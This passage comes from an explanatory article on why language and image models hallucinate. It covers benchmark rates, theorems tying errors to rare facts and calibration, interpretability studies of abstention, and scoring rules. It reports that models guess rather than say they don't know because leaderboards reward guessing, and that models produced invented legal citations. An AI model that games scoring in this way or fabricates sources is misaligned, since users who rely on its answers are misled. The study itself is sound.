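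More reasoning didn't reliably lower the rate either. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4 percent without reasoning to 28.8 percent with a little, rose to 33.5 percent at the medium setting, and fell to 25.7 percent at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44 and 47 percent at every setting. Models that reasoned longer also wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

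Newer models had lower rates. Without search, GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8 percent and its successor, GPT-5.2-thinking, averaged 53.8 percent. The study doesn't cover the models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Questions about the news

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an outside audit of chatbots. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, the figure most headlines used, but that total includes missing or misleading attributions, which affected 31 percent. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20 percent of the answers, and this is the better guide to how often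 the facts were wrong. All the versions audited are now more than a year old.

### Invented sources and misused ones

Invented citations are the best-known kind of hallucination, and in some conditions they have become uncommon. For its research questions, HalluHard distinguishes claims whose reference failed from claims that the source's content didn't support, though one claim can fail in both ways.

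| Model | Reference failed | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, both models usually cited something real, but they often credited it with statements it didn't contain. The researchers suggest this is because a paper's title appears all over the web, while its details may appear only in the full text. In this test the models also couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so some were probably describing papers they had seen only in part.

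The same researchers asked models short questions about papers and artworks, some real but obscure and others invented. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented ones and hallucinated more about the real ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. A user who tests a chatbot by asking about a made-up paper may therefore put too much trust in its answers about obscure real ones.

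News reports in late 2026 described a Stanford study that went further, finding that the newest models almost never invent references. Court records seem to conflict with that finding. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, compared with about 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Voss's article is not a strong source, but even if these counts are only roughly right, the number of cases rose steeply.

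Both findings can be true, because the tracker counts cases and the study measures a rate. The tracker's cumulative total can never fall, and it rises as more people use AI to write legal documents. If people filed 500,000 AI-assisted documents in a year, with ten citations in each, a model that invented one citation in 3,500 would produce about 1,400 false citations. That would be enough to account for the whole increase if each appeared in a different case. Yet a researcher who checked 300 of the model's references would most likely find no invented ones. Nobody knows how many such documents people file, but at a plausible number, even a very reliable model could cause hundreds of incidents.

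Court cases also lag behind the technology. A judge's decision in June may concern a document written months earlier, with a model that was already old or a free one that had no access to search. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's widely used database of these incidents includes both lawyers and people who represent themselves, many of whom have no subscription to a legal database where they could check a citation. Judges and opposing lawyers now look for false citations, so they catch some that would once have gone unnoticed.

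Fabricated quotations like those in the sanctions case are probably harder to eliminate than made-up cases. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read the judgment to notice that a model has misquoted a real case or misstated what the court decided. In HalluHard, about a third of the claims about legal cases failed the check even when the models could search the web.

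## Why would a model trained on true text state falsehoods?

Some of a model's false statements repeat myths, mistakes and hoaxes from its training text. But Kalai and colleagues proved that even a model pretrained only on true statements will generate false ones if its probabilities match the text well and the text mentions many facts only once. The proof applies to models before post-training.

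### Why generating is harder than judging

The proof uses the pretrained model to classify plausible statements in the test described earlier, where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability of more than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The valid statements come from the same source as the training text, and "I don't know" counts as valid.

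Theorem 1 relates the judge's error rate to the model's:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of errors in what the model generates.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

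The factor of 2 comes from the ways the judge can fail, one of which is accepting an error. The |E| errors together make up half of the test, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates each accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The judge may also reject valid statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 20 percent of real text, and so 10 percent of the test. A calibrated model also assigns 20 percent of its probability to statements below the threshold. Very little of this can go to valid statements, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Errors therefore get nearly 20 percent, again about twice the judge's error rate of 10 percent.

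When a model is asked for someone's birthday, there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. For questions, a second version of the theorem divides the largest number of valid answers to any question by the smallest number of wrong ones, which here gives 2/364. If the model is wrong 15 percent of the time as a judge and δ is 0.005, its error rate when answering is at least 2 × 0.15 − 2/364 − 0.005, or about 29 percent.

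Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70 percent of real text but the model gives them 80 percent of its probability. Scaling their probabilities down would improve the model's score at predicting text, so once training has made all such improvements, δ should be near zero. As evidence, OpenAI cites GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, although calibration on such questions isn't quite what δ measures.

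The theorem holds for any model, including one that never errs because it always answers "I don't know." Suppose only 10 percent of the answers in its training text are abstentions. The judge rejects every real fact, so err_iiv is 45 percent. But δ is 90 percent, because the model puts all its probability on a reply that should get 10 percent. Twice err_iiv minus δ is zero, so the bound allows an error rate of zero. A model can therefore avoid errors on facts that the judge can't recognize only if it is badly calibrated, which pretraining tends to prevent.

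### Facts that appear only once

A model has trouble telling valid statements from errors when no pattern separates them. It can learn the patterns of English spelling, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out another person's. For arbitrary facts like these, a model's error rate depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a method for estimating such quantities, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

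Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she sees only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. The reasoning starts with one of the 1,000 records, picked at random. The chance that its species is missing from the other 999 is exactly 5 percent, since this happens only for species with a single record. The next bird is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with 1,000 earlier records instead of 999.

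Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. Suppose ten examples give Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 percent, even though two of the four people appear only once, because the rate is a share of mentions rather than of distinct facts.

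Theorem 3 uses this rate to limit how accurate a pretrained model can be. It makes several simplifying assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers, independently of all other questions. There is only one way to write each answer. The training text contains no errors, though it may contain abstentions, and the model faces questions in the same proportions as in training. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

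err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The table applies the theorem to birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.2 and perfect calibration.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −71% |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

For a model with 10,000 training examples, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is negative, so it is uninformative. The bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. This doesn't mean that small training sets are safer. The third term allows for the chance that the singleton rate misstates the share of unseen facts or that the model's guesses happen to be right, and in a small sample that allowance is larger than the singleton rate.

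The main step in the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, is to imagine that chance picks the answers to questions that the training text never answered, and does so after training has finished. This works because the model has learned nothing about those answers. Whatever the judge does, it will on average be wrong on half the test statements about them. In the earlier example, a judge that knew 70 percent of birthdays and had never seen the other 30 percent would have an error rate of 15 percent. By Theorem 1, the model's error rate is about twice the judge's, or 30 percent, which is the whole share of unseen facts.

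The supplement also describes a calibrated model that comes close to the limit by memorizing every answer in the training text and guessing at random on other questions. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20 percent, its error rate is at most 20.1 percent, so no calibrated model could do much better.

This model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent false statements. It says "I don't know" as often as the text does on each question, which may be much less often than it lacks the answer.

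### Capitals, birthdays and letters

The training text names every country's capital many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors about capitals, and models rarely make them. The same is true of Einstein's birthday. The theorem does give reason to expect errors about facts that appear only once, such as a date of birth found in a single obituary or a remark in the minutes of a town meeting.

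Much of the web may appear only once in training data, partly because developers remove duplicates. Many collections also contain a few very common items and a great many rare ones, and in these a roughly constant share of items often appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. More text therefore teaches a model more facts but may also add new facts that appear only once.

Models can also miscount letters because they receive words as tokens, which hide most of the letters. "DEEPSEEK", for example, may be split into "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". In ten trials, OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, and it answered 2 or 3. Other models from early 2025 gave answers as high as 7. A model doesn't need to have seen the answer before, because the spelling is enough to work it out. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, wrote the word out letter by letter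 and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as OpenAI assumes, the difference came from how they represented the problem.

Theorem 1 covers these errors too, since it doesn't depend on why the judge fails. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so "She" can't affect whether it continues with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the model must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on.

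Models have often invented references to books and papers, and these errors are harder to explain. Publications are usually listed in several places, such as publishers' catalogues and authors' web pages, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality (2026)* similarly argues, mathematically, that a model with limited memory can't give high confidence to all the facts it has learned without giving some non-facts the same confidence. Experiments with small models trained on random strings, and with a larger model fine-tuned on made-up identifiers and real ISBNs, produced this pattern. Hallucinations rose sharply when training put more weight on recognizing facts. Even a model that had seen every fact many times might therefore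 state false ones.

### Evidence from real and artificial data

The singleton bound goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out prompts and abstentions. The paper shows that, apart from small correction terms, a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, minus its miscalibration. One of its examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that uses equally good predictions to write whole posts will describe lunches that never happened. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, roughly half of those that a calibrated model generates will be false.

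Kalai and Vempala contrast these arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from rules that a model can learn. They found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts, or about facts that appear repeatedly in its training data.

Researchers had already found that models do badly on rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. For "Where was Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with 10,000.

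The counts of relevant documents were rough. In a check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Human accuracy on a similar set of questions was highest for those with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder.

To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because the first model already did badly on them.

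These results support the idea that models learn rare facts poorly, but they don't test the singleton bound, because they measure accuracy rather than hallucination and a fact that appears in ten documents isn't a singleton. BLOOM's low score on such facts suggests that the bound explains only part of the problem, and that models also fail to learn many facts they have seen several times.

Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that good accuracy on these facts might take a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM has. That now looks too pessimistic, given that Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of AA-Omniscience's specialist questions without search. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes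 persistent failures on rare knowledge even as models have grown.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton relation most directly, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 percent by changing how often statements were repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. This is consistent with the bound, which doesn't require the hallucination rate to reach 100 percent because miscalibration also rose.

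Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four language models on artificial biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Again, a lower rate meant fewer hallucinations. They also tested the theory's link between hallucination and calibration by deliberately making models overconfident. Late in the training of the small model T5-Small, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times. The model's calibration got worse and its hallucination rate fell by about 40 percent, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

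This worked less well on the two versions of GPT-2 tested, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training made these models hallucinate more, and repeating them early reduced hallucinations by only 8 to 10 percent. Miscalibration evidently reduces hallucinations only if it moves probability away from statements that the model is unsure about.

The experiments fit the theory, but they used small, old models and artificial facts. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the paper tested.

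Testing the relation in a leading model would be much harder, because it would require counting how often each fact appears in trillions of tokens, in all its different wordings, and measuring calibration over facts instead of words. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data (2026)* suggests that one can estimate the hallucination rate of a well-calibrated model from simple statistics of the training data. That seems optimistic, since Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relation varied considerably with the type and size of the model and with the data. The singleton rate is better evidence of which subjects a model will make errors on than of how many errors it will make.

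### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They assume that every question has one correct answer, and count a model as hallucinating if there is even one question it doesn't answer correctly. Their proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

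We can number all the models of some broad class, such as those that run in a reasonable time, and number all possible questions. We can then imagine a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is wrong at least once in this world. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of models 1 through n, then model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every later question, and each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

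The proof shows that for any model there is some possible world in which it makes mistakes, but not that it makes mistakes in the actual world, because the invented facts are chosen to defeat it. Xu and colleagues extend the conclusion to real models, arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. But the theorem gives no reason to think that people's questions resemble the invented ones.

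Models can more easily avoid stating falsehoods when a task takes too long to compute. No current model could list every 50-letter string of As and Bs, because there are more than a quadrillion, but it could say that it can't.

Being wrong on infinitely many questions may not matter in practice either. A model that failed on every question longer than a million pages would be wrong infinitely often, but nobody would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a suitable training method and enough good data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, even though infinitely many questions still cause one.

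When the facts are arbitrary, "enough" data must cover nearly everything users will ask. This is compatible with the singleton bound, which applies to the data a model actually has. Suzuki and colleagues show only that computability theory doesn't explain the errors people see, and that the causes must lie in the data or the training method.

OpenAI gives a simpler reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system could answer questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge. But they maintain that a model trained only on examples will hallucinate in some possible world if it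 ever answers a question it hasn't seen.

OpenAI's example disproves the strongest version of the claim, but a system that can answer only a fixed list of questions could not do most of what a chatbot does. Other theorems suggest that models face a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output.

Post-training can make δ large, and the bound in the singleton theorems then no longer forces a model to make errors. Santosh Vempala, OpenAI's co-author at Georgia Tech, said in a talk in December 2025 that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. In the birthday example with a singleton rate of 20 percent, a model could do this by abstaining on the roughly 20 percent of questions whose answers it had never seen. It would have to recognize which questions those were, and its developers would have to prefer an abstention to a guess, but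 most of the tests they use don't score abstentions higher than guesses.

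## Why do models answer when they could say "I don't know"?

Most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses looks better than one that abstains. Developers use these scores to decide which models to build and release. Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that models often have signals that favor abstaining, but that these signals can be mistaken or too weak to prevent an answer.

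### How scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday. OpenAI points out that a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, the lucky guesses add up. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, because some answer always has a chance of being right, however unsure the model is.

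A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50 percent. A penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90 percent. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining scores three-quarters of a point, the threshold is again 75 percent.

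Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that featured on popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The grading models are told to give 5 or 6 points to a fair answer with some problems, such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer that is partly false.

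OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but they can influence the developers who build the models. Developers compare scores when they choose training data and methods, so they may drop a change that prevents many errors but slightly lowers the share of correct answers. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how often it happens. Post-training also favors guessing over "I don't know" whenever the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.

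### Putting the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. It gives the first answer if they are and abstains if they aren't. The researchers tried this consistency check on four models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

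| Model | Correct | Correct with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every 100 questions, the check removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones. Many users would welcome that trade, but on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, it would lower GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. The check would instead raise GPT-5's score if the leaderboard deducted more than 7/30 of a point, or about a quarter, for each wrong answer. With a deduction of slightly more than half a point, the check would raise all four models' scores.

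The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, an approach they call an "open rubric". They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, each expressed as the equivalent credit for abstaining. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. GPT-5's score rose from 0.50 to 0.51 with no penalty, and from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1.

When there was no penalty for wrong answers, the gain came from a different procedure. The instructions for that case tell the model always to make its best guess, so when its two answers disagreed, the researchers had it choose the better one instead of abstaining. At the other penalties, the check also helped when the question didn't mention scoring, so most of the incentive to adopt it comes from the penalty itself.

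Stating the rule does change how models behave, though. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The researchers also compared GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini, in a new run whose figures differ somewhat from those OpenAI published earlier:

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
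| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini on the ordinary test but more accurate when both models were told to guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right, which suggests that it had mostly been abstaining on questions it couldn't answer.

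Models don't abstain enough when wrong answers are heavily penalized. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Simply asking a model to abstain when it doesn't know can fail too. When OpenAI asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three wrong dates.

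Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to real use. In ordinary conversation, a model has to infer how much an error would matter. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm, but overstating how many people an elevator can carry could be dangerous.

The experiment also used models that had already been trained. It shows that a different scoring rule would reward a safer method, but not that training models under such a rule would reduce hallucinations. The results on AA-Omniscience are encouraging. Gemini 4 Argon answers only about 2 percent of the test's questions wrongly, so a developer can build a capable model that seldom guesses, at least on a test that tells models to answer only if they are confident.

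### Recognizing a familiar name

Scoring may explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside a model when it answers a particular question. The arithmetic of guessing applies to any model, but the evidence about internal mechanisms comes mostly from small models and is less certain to apply to the leading models of late 2026.

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Researchers can train a second network to break these lists into "features", patterns that tend to be active for one kind of content, such as a particular person or a type of mistake. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the model's output changes.

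*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Anthropic's researchers, found that features that represent being unable to answer are active by default when the model acts as an assistant. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress these, which allows the model to answer. By strengthening or weakening the features, the researchers could make the model answer questions when it lacked the information, or decline when it had the information.

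This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is well known, so his name can switch off the default refusal even if the model can't name a paper he wrote. The researchers found some evidence that this caused an actual hallucination about an author's papers. It would also explain why the models in the HalluHard study often declined questions about invented papers but hallucinated more about obscure real ones.

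More knowledge can make it harder for a model to decide when to abstain. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model with some knowledge has to assess whether it can answer each one.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found similar features in two smaller open models, versions of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. "LeBron James" activated a feature for known names. The made-up player "Wilson Brown" activated one for unknown names, as did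 "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which resemble the titles of a famous film and a famous song.

To test whether these features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names of each type. It declined some, and nearly all when they strengthened the "unknown" feature. When they altered the model's weights so it could no longer represent this feature, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

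The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by interfering with recall. To answer a question about a person, later parts of the model retrieve facts associated with the person's name. Ferrando and colleagues found that these parts paid less attention to the name when the "unknown" feature was stronger, even if the model had learned facts about the person.

Yet the model made little use of the same information when asked directly whether it knew a name. It leaned toward "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, even for unknown names, and strengthening the features changed this only slightly.

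These interventions are good evidence that recognizing a name influences whether a model answers, but they don't show how many of its hallucinations start this way. Anthropic's researchers also chose examples where their method had worked, and warn that it couldn't explain many others. They couldn't tell whether the features reflect any deeper self-knowledge in the model or just a guess based on how familiar a name is.

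### Signals to abstain that come too late

A question can be unanswerable even if every name in it is familiar. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They mixed answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which they had removed.

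Before writing its first token, a model scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

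The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did detect that something was missing. Even so, they leaned toward answering about 30 percent of the unanswerable questions in the test set and toward abstaining on 32 percent of the answerable ones. Simply making them more cautious would therefore have replaced one kind of mistake with the other.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model responsible for the decision. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions as widely as possible. Next, they pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed, and counted a component as part of the circuit if its gate resisted the push. The median circuit contained 5.2 percent of a model's components. Components that promoted answering were mostly in earlier layers,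 while those that promoted abstaining tended to act near the end, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

Amplifying the components that promote abstaining by up to three times reduced wrongly answered questions from 30 to 20 percent but raised wrongly declined ones from 32 to 42 percent. Amplifying the components that promote answering had roughly the opposite effect. Even amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

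Removing the components that promote abstaining made models answer more often, as expected. But removing the components thought to promote answering also made them answer more often, and made them much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Those components also seem to help the model distinguish the two kinds of question, so a simple contest between "answer" and "abstain" is an incomplete description.

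A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity made the right decision 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the models' own tendencies. This supports the idea that models contain useful information that they don't fully use. The classifier also worked on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, although Nguyen and colleagues did their detailed analysis on the smaller ones. The team didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so the results don't explain why a model gives the wrong date for a birthday that is on record.

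### Facts that a model has but doesn't use

Models give some wrong answers even though they can recall the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a test built to find such errors. Most of its questions describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar candidates, then add a fact that rules one of them out. In a simplified example, the model has to decide whether a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. It may still choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with the theory.

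For each of the 2,925 questions, Hu and colleagues also asked two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each candidate. The table gives the results for four models at their higher reasoning settings, without search.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when both facts were right | Share of errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
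| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |

Knowing the facts helped, but in between about a third and four-fifths of the errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. The models got both wrong in at most 5.5 percent of their errors. With less reasoning, Claude's overall error rate was 23.9 percent and DeepSeek's was 37.2 percent. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, errors almost disappeared, so the models could usually make the comparison when given the facts.

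Hu and colleagues made a second set of 500 questions about everyday choices, inspired by questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. On this set, error rates ranged from 3.6 percent for Gemini to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

The researchers attribute the errors to common associations in the training text, which outweigh the detail that should decide the answer. Their supporting theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also couldn't count how often the associations appear in the models' training data. A preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors, because every model did better when the wrong candidate was more famous. The association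 would have to be with a specific fact, such as an award or a university.

TrapQA's questions are designed to trap models, so its error rates don't show how common such mistakes are in normal use. It also makes the model choose between two options and doesn't test abstention. But its results suggest that a model that declined to answer only when it lacked a fact would still make many of these errors, because it has the facts and fails to apply them.

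### What post-training changes

Developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" during post-training. According to Gemma 2's technical report, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, adding examples that encourage refusals improved the model's factuality. Ferrando and colleagues found their name-recognition features in the version of Gemma from before post-training, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing ability to recognize names to refusal. If so, the chat model also inherited the mistakes in that ability, such as treating a familiar name as a sign that it has learned the fact in question.

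Post-training may add errors as well. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 research by Gekhman and colleagues showing that models have difficulty acquiring new facts during fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. An example that confidently answers a question the model can't answer may teach it to give an answer whether or not it has the information. Human ratings could have a similar effect, because a rater who can't check a date may prefer a specific answer to "I don't know". WildBench's instructions similarly favor specific answers over abstentions.

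OpenAI reported that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which is a loss for anyone who relies on the model's probabilities. Yet Kalai and colleagues write that models "should be poorly calibrated" after post-training. They mean calibration to the training text, which a model must lose if it is to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. Its stated confidence in the answers it gives could still be accurate.

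## Why do image models get details wrong?

Image generators draw details that contradict the prompt, and vision-language models report details that aren't in the picture. In both tasks, the wrong detail is often the usual one, such as a clock showing 10:10 or a chicken with two legs. The models have learned what such pictures normally look like, and this can outweigh the prompt or picture they are given.

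### How a prompt steers a picture

A diffusion model removes noise step by step, guided by the prompt. A network called a text encoder first turns each of the prompt's tokens into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. At each step, the model assigns every token a weight for each region of the unfinished picture, then feeds information from the tokens into that region in proportion to those weights. This is called cross-attention. If the prompt is "a red apple and a green pear", most of the weight for the region that is turning into an apple should go to "red" and "apple".

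Most diffusion systems then exaggerate the prompt's influence. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt (c) and once without it (u), and the software uses u + g(c − u), where g is a setting called guidance. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model from 2022, normally uses a g of 7.5. If a predicted value is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the software uses 0.95.

No step in this process counts the objects or compares the finished picture with the prompt, so details can get lost. "Four apples" makes apples likely in many regions, but the total depends on how those regions develop together. Colors can end up on the wrong object because the weights are only approximate, so "red" may also influence the pear. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) describes "swapping", in which two objects exchange colors, and "leakage", in which a color spreads to the background.

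Image models get spatial relations wrong because of how many text encoders are trained. CLIP, an encoder many generators have used, was trained to match captions with pictures. It can usually do this by recognizing the objects a caption names, so training does little to make it represent which object is on the left.

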